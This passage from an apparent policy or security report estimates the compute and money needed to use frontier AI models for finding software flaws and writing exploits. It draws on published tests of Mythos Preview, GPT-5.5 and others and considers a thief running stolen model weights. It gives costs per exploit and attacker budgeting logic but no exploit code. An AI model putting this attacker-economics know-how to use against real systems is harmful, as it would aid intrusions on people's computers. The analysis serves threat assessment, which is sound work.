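The 2-hour figure is also odd, because AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens, and that GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. A model with a 2-hour horizon should often fail on tasks at least four times as long. The July figures probably come from a trend line through a year of frontier models, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already above that line. If so, the jump from 2 hours to 14 describes a typical frontier model, and the strongest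 ones needed the extra tokens less, at least on tasks of this kind.

Newer models may need large token budgets just as much on harder tasks. AISI found that they generally gain more from large budgets than older models do. The frontier trend over the past year was about 60% steeper when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the improvement between generations came from solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. Using fewer tokens on tasks that older models could already do contributed less consistently.

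### Where extra tokens make little difference

Beyond cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five well-known benchmarks. The increases ranged from less than one doubling to more than nine, so the raw gains are hard to compare. Dividing each gain by the number of doublings puts them on the same scale:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Budget increase, in tokens | Gain, in points | Gain per doubling |
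|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

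TerminalBench shows almost no raw gain only because its token budget rose so little. The models tested on it were all still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models. On the software benchmarks, most of the benefit comes earlier. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench, which grades a model's replies in medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget over 600 times as large added a third of a point.

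The way the runs ended helps explain this. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers per run, but used a second model to stop any run that produced three equivalent answers in a row. When the models got no feedback on their answers, this rule ended every HealthBench run and 92% of SWE-Bench Pro runs, so a larger budget would not have helped those runs. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the runs used up all their tokens. A scaffold that pushed the models to try something new might get more out of the same budget, so the plateaus partly reflect how the test was set up.

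AISI concludes that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and least where feedback is weak or missing. Exploit development fits the first case well, because the agent can run the exploit to see whether it works. Searching for an unknown flaw probably fits it less well, because an agent may read a lot of code without any sign of whether it is getting closer. The agents in AISI's cyber tasks also received a reliable signal when they succeeded, which an attacker would have to set up separately.

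A large budget also cannot make up for a weak model. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled, despite a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another model with public weights, did worse than Sonnet 4.5. At DeepSeek's prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19, so the $85 for one Opus run would have paid for about 70 of them. But the extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same place each time. This is one reason someone might steal a frontier model when others are free to download.

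## Many parallel attempts and the cost of checking them

On many tasks, a model fails most of its runs but succeeds in a few. Someone who can pay for enough runs and recognise a success can then make up for the low success rate. Extra runs don't help when the model gets stuck at the same place every time.

### The chance of a success and its expected cost

Let p be the chance that a single run succeeds. The run fails with probability 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Otherwise at least one succeeds:

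**chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Let E be the average number of runs up to and including the first success. The operator always pays for one run. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the operator is back at the start with another E runs to expect. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If a run costs c on average:

**expected cost per success = c / p**

Suppose a run costs $20 and succeeds 1% of the time. The expected cost per success is $2,000, but 100 runs have only a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A 95% chance takes 299 runs, or about $6,000. Someone who needs one particular result should therefore budget about three times the expected cost. Luck matters less to someone who wants ten results, because the expected cost is $20,000 and about $31,000 gives a 95% chance of getting all ten.

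Tests with few runs easily miss success rates this low. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of unsolved mathematics problems that each model gets four runs to solve. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each run would fail all four runs 96% of the time. The evaluator would then record a zero, even though a thief with $6,000 to spend on runs would probably get a solution.

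### Paying for speed

Unlike the steps of a single run, independent runs can all go at once. Suppose each of the $20 runs takes three hours. The operator starts a batch, checks the results when it finishes, and starts another batch only if every run failed:

| Copies running at once | Average time to first success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 days | $2,000 |
| 10 | 31 hours | $2,090 |
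| 100 | 4.7 hours | $3,150 |
| 299 | 3.2 hours | $6,290 |

Larger batches use more computing time because the last batch often contains more successes than the operator needs. Running ten copies at once is almost ten times as fast as running one at a time and uses only 5% more computing time. Going from 100 copies to 299 doubles the computing time but saves only an hour and a half, since no batch can finish in less than three hours. A single 300-hour run would use as much computing time as 100 of these three-hour runs, but extra copies would not shorten it.

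Parallel runs need more hardware at any one moment. The copies on a server share the model's weights, and because they begin with the same prompt, the server has to process that prompt only once. But each copy then builds up its own history, and the stored keys and values for 100 histories take up far more chip memory than those for one.

Ten copies are enough for a thief who can wait a day or two if the success rate is 1%, but at 0.01% they would take about four months and $200,000.

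### Why real runs fall short of the formula

Researchers call this method repeated sampling. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured its coverage, the share of problems that at least one of a model's attempts solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250, surpassing the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result from any model.

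But 56% is far less than the formula predicts. If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 18 attempts would have solved 95% of them and 250 would have solved them all. The model failed all 250 attempts on 44% of the problems, so its success rate on any one of them is probably below about 1.2%, and for many it may be zero.

The formula fails here because p varies between problems. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and later attempts go to problems the model is less and less likely to solve. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, much as success rises with the token budget of a single run. On SWE-bench Lite, each doubling of attempts added about five percentage points to coverage on average. The model needed about six attempts per solved problem when it had one attempt at each problem,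 and about 450 when it had 250 at each, or perhaps half that if the operator stopped work on each problem once it was solved.

The same thing happened with later models on harder mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight. If the model had the same chance of solving every problem, two runs would have solved about 11. The runs even used different software, which should have made them less alike.

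On one math benchmark, a better model solved more problems than repeated runs of other models had. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in one run, while all previous runs by all models had together solved 13. Four of the 15 had not been solved before.

Each failure is also evidence that the model can't do the task at all. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 2% success rate and the other half are impossible for the model, for an average of 1%. For a task picked at random, 299 runs then give a 50% chance of success, instead of the 95% they would give if every task had a 1% success rate. After 100 failures, the probability that the task is possible has dropped from one in two to about one in nine, and spending another $20 on 100 more runs is less than a quarter as likely to produce a success as the first $20 was. At some point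 it makes sense to give up, if the operator has anything else to try.

Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes because they share the same training and usually the same prompt. Carlini's 16 agents all ran into the same compiler bug. Changing the prompt or the model may help. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection, so an older model will sometimes succeed where a newer one keeps failing. A thief could run some freely available models alongside the stolen one at little cost, though how much this would help is unclear.

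### Telling successes from failures

Both formulas assume that the operator knows which runs succeeded. A verifier, which can be a test, a program or a second model, makes that distinction. Brown and colleagues found that higher coverage directly improved performance in coding and formal proofs, where a computer can check each answer. In other domains, the right answer may be among 250 attempts without anyone knowing which one it is.

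*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes verifiers that never accept a wrong answer, such as proof checkers, from imperfect ones, such as software tests and models acting as judges. More attempts don't help an imperfect verifier tell right answers from the wrong ones it accepts. For example, suppose a test for the runs with a 1% success rate accepts every correct result but also 5% of the wrong ones. A hundred runs produce, on average, one correct result and about five wrong ones that pass. A thousand runs produce about ten correct results and fifty wrong ones that pass, so the share of accepted results that are correct stays at about one in six.

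Someone then has to go through the accepted results. If an expert needs half a day and charges $500 to check each one, the cost per success looks like this:

| Automatic test | Results for the expert to check | Computing | Expert time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts no wrong results | 0 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Accepts 5% of wrong results | 6 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| None | 100 | $2,000 | $50,000 | $52,000 |

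With no test, the expert spends 50 working days on each success, and free computing would cut the total cost by only 4%. A shortage of experts would therefore hurt such an operator far more than a shortage of chips. Tests can also reject correct results. If a test rejects half of them, the operator needs twice as many runs and may never notice the error.

Better models do not necessarily make checking easier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check, so a test that worked well with last year's model may let more errors through with this year's. Adding more AI judges can also let more errors through if the judges share blind spots. Suppose three judges vote independently on each answer. If each has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority accepts it 22% of the time. If the answer falls into a shared blind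 spot that raises each judge's chance to 70%, a majority accepts it 78% of the time, which is worse than using one judge.

Mathematics shows how much a good verifier can reduce the need for expert checking. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, need much less expert review. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe an OpenAI model's 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. A mathematician has to read the nine-line formal statement to make sure it states the intended theorem, and Lean checks the rest.

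When no perfect test exists, an operator can still run the easier check first. For its unsolved problems, Epoch AI has a program examine each proposed solution, and counts an accepted solution as a success once a mathematician confirms it.

Exploit development is close to the table's first row because an agent can test an exploit by running it. A report that code looks unsafe is closer to the last row until a person or another agent demonstrates the flaw.

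### One task, many targets or a team

People use "running many agents in parallel" for three different things, and their costs behave differently.

The formulas describe repeated attempts at one task. The operator needs that specific task solved, so the outcome depends on the model's chance of solving it. If that chance is zero, the money spent on the attempts is wasted.

In a search over many targets, the operator makes one or two runs on each target and accepts any successes. The cost per success then depends only on the average success rate. In the example where half the tasks are impossible, one run on each of 100 tasks still costs $2,000 and yields one success on average, whereas 299 runs on a single task have an even chance of yielding nothing. A criminal who would accept a flaw in any of a hundred programs can search this way, and Anthropic's thousand-run search of the operating system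 OpenBSD was also closer to this kind of search than to repeated attempts at one task.

Agents on a team divide the work and share what they find, so their runs are not independent. Raising 1 − p to the power of the team's size therefore does not give the team's chance of failure. The whole team counts as one attempt, which uses the total compute of all its members. If a task is too large for one agent to finish in time, a team may succeed where any number of separate runs would fail.

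### A search over 4,000 mathematics problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9.3% of the problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those tried.

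A result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to 1 million to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. That excludes failed attempts, and about ten problems failed for every one that produced a result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was $1,100 to $11,000 per result and $1,700 to $17,000 per complete solution. The failed attempts may well have cost more than the successful ones.

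Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had reported that the tokens needed to find ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much it spent on problems it failed to solve. If the hit rate was the same as in October and each failure cost as much as a success, the ten solutions would have cost about $21,500, which is still cheap but more than ten times the published figure.

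Even with the correction, a small operator could supply the computing needed. At three hours for each of 4,000 problems, the whole search comes to 12,000 hours. If an hour of ChatGPT Pro computing means one copy running for an hour (it may mean several working together), ten copies could repeat the search in 50 days.

Checking the results was harder to speed up. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. For the others, readers had to rely on the written argument, and within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 others. The 372 results had taken about 1,100 hours of computing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field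 Already In Shock* (2026) quotes *Scientific American*'s estimate that mathematicians would need months to work through everything and judge which ideas are new.

An attacker has less to do at this stage. Mathematicians want to understand a proof, while an attacker only needs the exploit to work.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A month before that release, OpenAI used the same model very differently, to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions can break down was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million prizes each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 agents found a solution that breaks down, and that Lean confirmed the proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that tried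 different approaches and pooled their insights, which addresses the problem of runs repeating each other's mistakes.

The agents needed 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write the proof in Lean and check it. In a post quoting OpenAI's figures, Willison reports that the agents produced about 130 billion output tokens and exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem alone. They sent about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they spent most of their effort on their own work.

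OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens the agents used on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. Navier–Stokes's share would be $6.5 million, which is at least several hundred times the cost per success of the October search.

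A few agents would not have been enough for this task. 130 billion tokens spread over 10,000 agents and 88 hours is about 41 tokens per second per agent, a plausible speed for an agent writing almost without a break. A smaller team might have wasted less effort and needed fewer tokens in total. But if the work did take 880,000 agent-hours, ten agents would have needed about ten years.

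## Measured costs of finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to repair important software, in a program called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published the same day, describes Anthropic's tests of the model and what some of them cost. It gives the price of a whole search as well as that of the successful run, which few others have done.

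### Searching a program file by file

The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine with no internet access. The model rates each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. The researchers then start one agent per file, beginning with the highest-rated files, and ask it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions, and reports either no flaw or a flaw with a demonstration. A final agent reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and serious. Because each agent has its own file, hundreds of agents are less likely to report the same flaw.

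About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000, an average of up to $20 per run. They found several dozen lesser flaws and a 27-year-old one that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found this older flaw cost under $50. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, cost about $10,000 and found a number of flaws, three of which FFmpeg's developers had fixed by April. The researchers thought the FFmpeg flaw they described in detail would be hard to exploit.

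### The $50 run and the $20,000 search

Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody knew in advance which of the thousand runs would find that flaw, so anyone who wanted it would have had to pay for all of them, at a total cost of up to $20,000. For someone willing to accept any of the findings, the cost per finding would have been far lower, at most $500 if there were 40.

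Suppose each run has a one in a thousand chance of finding a flaw as serious as the main one. The expected cost of finding the first such flaw is $20,000, but a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3,000 runs, which cost about $60,000.

A single success is also weak evidence about the true success rate. For one success in a thousand runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. At $20 per run, the expected cost of a success could be anywhere from $3,600 to $790,000. The true rate for similar programs may well be lower than one in a thousand, because Anthropic chose which searches to write about after seeing the results.

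Most of the agents were also reading files that didn't contain the flaw. Another thousand runs on OpenBSD would find a second, equally serious flaw only if one exists, so the $60,000 is better understood as a budget for finding one such flaw somewhere in several programs like OpenBSD.

In a broader test, Anthropic ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model gained full control of ten fully patched targets, or about one success per 700 runs. The 95% range is much narrower here, from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 380. Anthropic didn't publish the cost. At $20 per run, a success would have cost about $14,000, though runs on small programs may cost less than runs on an operating system.

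### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate tasks with separate costs. The best-known test of exploitation gave each model five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Anthropic ran the test, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials (72%), and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in two. On average, a working exploit therefore took about 1.4 runs with Mythos Preview and 125 with Opus 4.6.

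Anthropic did not publish the cost of the trials, which were easier than a real attack on Firefox. Every trial started from a known crash. The test program also lacked some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The trials therefore show that failed runs add little to the cost of turning a known crash into an exploit, but they do not measure the cost of finding the flaw or escaping the sandbox.

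Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on n-days in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. From a list of 100 known flaws, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote a working exploit for more than half of them. Carlini and colleagues describe two of these exploits, both of which give an ordinary user full control of the machine. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. They chose these two to show what the model could do, so most of the others were probably no harder. If failed attempts also cost no more than $2,000 each, a working exploit costs less than $4,000 on average, including the failed attempts. Both exploits need a setting that is turned off on most well-protected machines.

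Two later studies include enough failures to calculate a cost per success. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with three runs per flaw for each model. The models were given the patch for each flaw, and all of V8's standard defences were switched on. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 21 recent patches for the Windows kernel, also with three runs for each. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the models had to work out each flaw by comparing the compiled program before and after the patch.

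Making a program crash is a much easier goal than taking control of it. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports that agents trying to trigger known Linux kernel flaws cost $4.00 to $4.70 per flaw, failures included. Lee and Brumley cite a success rate of 56% for that study, which implies about $8 per success. The table compares this with Mythos Preview's results:

| Study | Software | Goal | Flaws solved | Cost per flaw solved |
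|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Patch-to-PoC* | Linux kernel | Crash | 56% | about $8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Windows kernel | Crash | 18 of 21 | about $120 |
| Lee and Brumley | V8 | Full exploit | 18 of 41 | about $1,400 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Windows kernel | Full exploit | 8 of 21 | about $2,000 |

On Windows, a full exploit cost about 16 times as much as a crash. Xiao and colleagues report that the eight exploits cost $15,700 in total but don't say whether this includes the failed runs. It probably does, because $15,700 over 63 runs is about $250 per run, close to the $204 average for Mythos Preview's runs on V8.

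In the V8 results, the cost per exploit also rose quickly after the easier flaws had been exploited. In a second set of runs, the test software sent the model occasional reminders, such as that it was running out of turns. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sets together produced exploits for 21 flaws, three more than the first set alone. Runs with reminders cost $299 on average. At that price, repeating only the runs for the 23 flaws left unsolved by the first set would have cost about $20,600, or nearly $7,000 for each additional exploit.

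A low cost per success can also hide how little a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working in Codex, exploited one of the 41 flaws at an average of $10 per run, or about $1,230 for the one success. The Decoder gives a higher total of $3,075 for GPT-5.5's runs in Codex. Either way, GPT-5.5's cost per exploit is in the same range as Mythos Preview's. But an attacker who needed an exploit for one of the other 17 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited would not have gotten it from three runs of GPT-5.5 on that flaw.

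### An easier target in January 2026

Publicly available models could write exploits for simpler software before Mythos Preview. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. An agent built on Opus 4.5 had found the flaw. Heelan set up six scenarios with different defences and goals, and allowed each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens. A run that used all 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

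The agents wrote over 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour each. The hardest scenario needed more than the usual limit, and GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens, at a cost of about $50. But Heelan was running four agents at once and puts the true cost at about $150.

QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex, so these prices don't apply to a major browser. Heelan concluded from the experiment that using more tokens kept producing solutions to harder challenges until the budget ran out. Heelan expects that the number of tokens a group can process in a given time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its ability to break into computers. If Heelan is right, a shortage of chips would limit an attacker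 more than the low price of a single exploit suggests.

### Linux and FreeBSD

The costs above come mostly from searches that succeeded. Mythos Preview also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. The model wrote nearly a dozen exploits that combined two to four Linux flaws, but an attacker must already have an account on the machine to use them.

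Anthropic gave no cost for the Linux scans, which produced no remote exploits. If there were 3,000 scans at $20 each, they cost $60,000. Treating each scan as one attempt, 3,000 failures suggest a success rate below about 1 in 1,000, so a remote exploit would cost at least $20,000 on average and possibly far more. This bound is rough because many scans presumably found nothing the model could try to exploit.

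With the same method, the model took several hours to search hundreds of files in FreeBSD, another operating system, and produce a complete remote exploit. The flaw had been there for 17 years, and the protections that would normally have stopped such an attack did not cover it. At $20 per file, 300 files would cost $6,000.

An attacker willing to target either system could therefore have succeeded for several thousand dollars, but one who needed to break into Linux could have spent ten times as much and failed.

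### What the AI Cyber Challenge paid for

The US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched 54 million lines of code for planted flaws and tried to repair them. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, plus 18 that nobody had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

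DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the final, gives $152 as the cost per successful submission, not per flaw found. A submission could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. One flaw could therefore count several times, and again for each team that found it. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 flaws. A single operator would probably pay less than that, because the seven teams did much of the same work.

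Language models accounted for only $82,000 of the total, and ordinary computing for the other 77%. Tokens can therefore make up less than half of the machine costs when an agent relies on heavy conventional testing. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), reported spending $181 per competition point and making over 100,000 language model requests.

The scaffold can affect cost as much as the choice of model does. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three scaffolds on the same ten real programs. They told the agent where outside data entered each program and asked it to cause a crash. In OpenCode, the model succeeded on all ten for $8.58, or 86 cents per success. In Cybench, it succeeded on five for $49.34, or about $9.90 per success. Lu and Chen suspect that Cybench discards useful history, so the agent has to repeat its analysis. They ran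 each combination only once per program, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold difference in cost per success.

### Tenable's half a million dollars a year

The security company Tenable tested Mythos Preview for a month as part of Project Glasswing. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* estimates that using the model as a continuous scanner could cost up to $500,000 per employee per year. The estimate is based on one analyst, who used over 10 billion tokens in a month at a cost of $41,700.

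This analyst was a heavy user. Tenable's 11 experts used about 40 billion tokens in total, an average of 3.6 billion each. At the same price per token, the average expert's usage would cost about $15,000 per month, or $180,000 per year.

A company that scans its code continuously pays this cost every month, while an attacker can stop after finding one good flaw. Tenable's figure is more useful as a price per token. The analyst paid about $4.20 per million tokens, roughly five times the price in AISI's network tests with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that rate, the $20,000 search of OpenBSD would have used nearly 5 billion tokens, or about 5 million per run.

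Tenable also found that the number and severity of the model's findings varied by as much as 30% between runs with the same prompt on the same code, so one scan is not enough to show that a program is free of flaws. Experts checked whether an attacker could reach the flaws and whether other defences already covered them, and concluded that many of the findings did not matter.

### Was Mythos Preview really better?

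Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos' abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached one conclusion about exploiting flaws and another about finding them.

On exploitation, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests and that GPT-5.5's release hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic released in April, and that other tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models. Combining about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that the April version is about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

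Harder tests also showed a large gap. Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview wrote 157 working exploits and Opus 4.6 wrote 15, with a limit of two hours per flaw and the main defences switched off. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, but outside researchers designed both tests, and Lee and Brumley checked the ExploitBench results. The results are therefore stronger evidence than those from the Firefox trials, which Anthropic designed and ran itself.

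It is less clear that Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month of Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. If the partners had spent all $100 million in the first month, they would have used less than $10,000 in credits per flaw. They probably spent much less, though some may have added their own money.

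If older models can also find the flaws, a thief with limited chips could search with a small, freely available model and use the stolen model only to write exploits.

The security company AISLE, which sells an AI tool for finding flaws, tried to show that small public models are enough for this work. Several of them recognised flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding. But AISLE gave them the relevant piece of code and hints about what to look for, so its test left out the search, which had accounted for nearly all of the $20,000. Even with this help, only one of eight models fully identified the OpenBSD flaw. Semgrep, another security company, gave public models the right files without hints, and none of them found the OpenBSD or FreeBSD flaw.

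However, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using generally available models to find other real flaws in operating system kernels, Windows drivers, device firmware and web applications.

Sceptics also cite curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview could have found. But AISLE says it later found six more confirmed flaws in curl, so the Mythos Preview scan had missed some.

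### Findings that nobody has checked

The number of flaws found depends on how many of the model's reports are right. According to Help Net Security's figures from 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The other 21,119 had received no outside review because there were too few reviewers. Anthropic may have sent out the most convincing reports first, in which case a smaller share of the rest would be real flaws.

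The model also tended to overrate the severity of its findings. Eight of the flaws it rated critical later received an independent rating, and only one of them was still rated critical. Carlini and colleagues had reported much better agreement in April, when their paid reviewers gave exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of 198 cases. The later raters gave more weight to what an attacker would need before using the flaw, such as an administrator's password.

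Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixed findings in 113 software projects. It counted even more findings that were withdrawn or duplicates, which led it to question Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings were real. The count doesn't refute the claim, because a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first. But a duplicate is less useful to an attacker, since the software's maker already knows about it.

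These doubts matter most for prices per finding. If only half of the OpenBSD findings were real, each real one cost twice as much. The prices for exploits are more reliable, because the tests above counted an exploit only when it worked.

### Compared with human researchers

Human experts have usually needed weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. WannaCry, the 2017 malware that spread through unpatched Windows machines, appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Given 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours, though again without the full browser's defences.

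The difference in money is smaller. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) assumes that a junior security tester charges $150 per hour. At that rate, two 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000, six times the cost of the average Windows exploit. An expert who can write a kernel exploit presumably charges more. The same study reports that an agent tested a practice network for $112, while a junior tester would have needed 8 to 16 hours and charged $1,200 to $2,400. The network was deliberately insecure, which made the agent's task easier.

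Google offers a $10,000 bounty to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for each of the V8 flaws that Lee and Brumley used, about seven times the average cost of Mythos Preview's exploits. DARPA says bug bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Bounties are a poor measure of an exploit's value to an attacker, who may be able to use it against many victims.

So the model costs several times less and is perhaps a hundred times faster. It also lets people without security skills do the work. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

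### Costs outside the published prices

Most published prices cover a single successful project, but an attacker who tries five programs and gets into one has to pay for all five. Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in a widely used program for running virtual machines but couldn't exploit it, and Anthropic didn't publish the cost of that attempt.

These costs also leave out people's time. Anthropic hired outside experts to check the model's reports, and Carlini and colleagues spent several days verifying and writing up the two Linux exploits. Tenable advises companies to budget for experienced engineers to check findings. An attacker can skip much of this work by testing the exploit and ignoring every flaw that doesn't lead to one, but somebody still has to build the scaffold and a test that detects success.

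An exploit that works in the laboratory may also fail against the real target. Carlini and colleagues expect that compiling Linux with different settings would break the exploits they describe. In these tests, the model had the exact version of the software and could crash it as often as it liked, while an attacker may have to guess the version and may get only one attempt. Lee and Brumley didn't measure how reliably an exploit works on an unknown version, or how much effort it takes to turn one into a usable attack that avoids detection.

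Xiao and colleagues note that a real campaign also has to find suitable victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. After getting in, the attacker has to move through the network, keep access and steal what they want. AISI's simulated attacks suggest that a model can do some of this for a few hundred dollars, but nobody was defending the simulated networks.

Heelan explains why using more tokens may help less at this stage. An agent can search for an exploit offline, fail thousands of times and then use the one that works. But inside a victim's network, a single mistake can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan suggests watching whether companies succeed in selling agents that run important computer systems without supervision, because those agents also have to work where one wrong action can't be undone.

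## Converting token bills into servers and days

Most of the costs cited so far are what a developer charges, or would charge, for tokens. Someone who runs stolen weights pays for chips and electricity instead, and a chip shortage stops them only if they don't have enough servers for enough days to do the work. A published cost can be converted into servers and days using either the dollar amount or the token count. The estimate from dollars is usually too high and the one from tokens too low, so it helps to calculate both.

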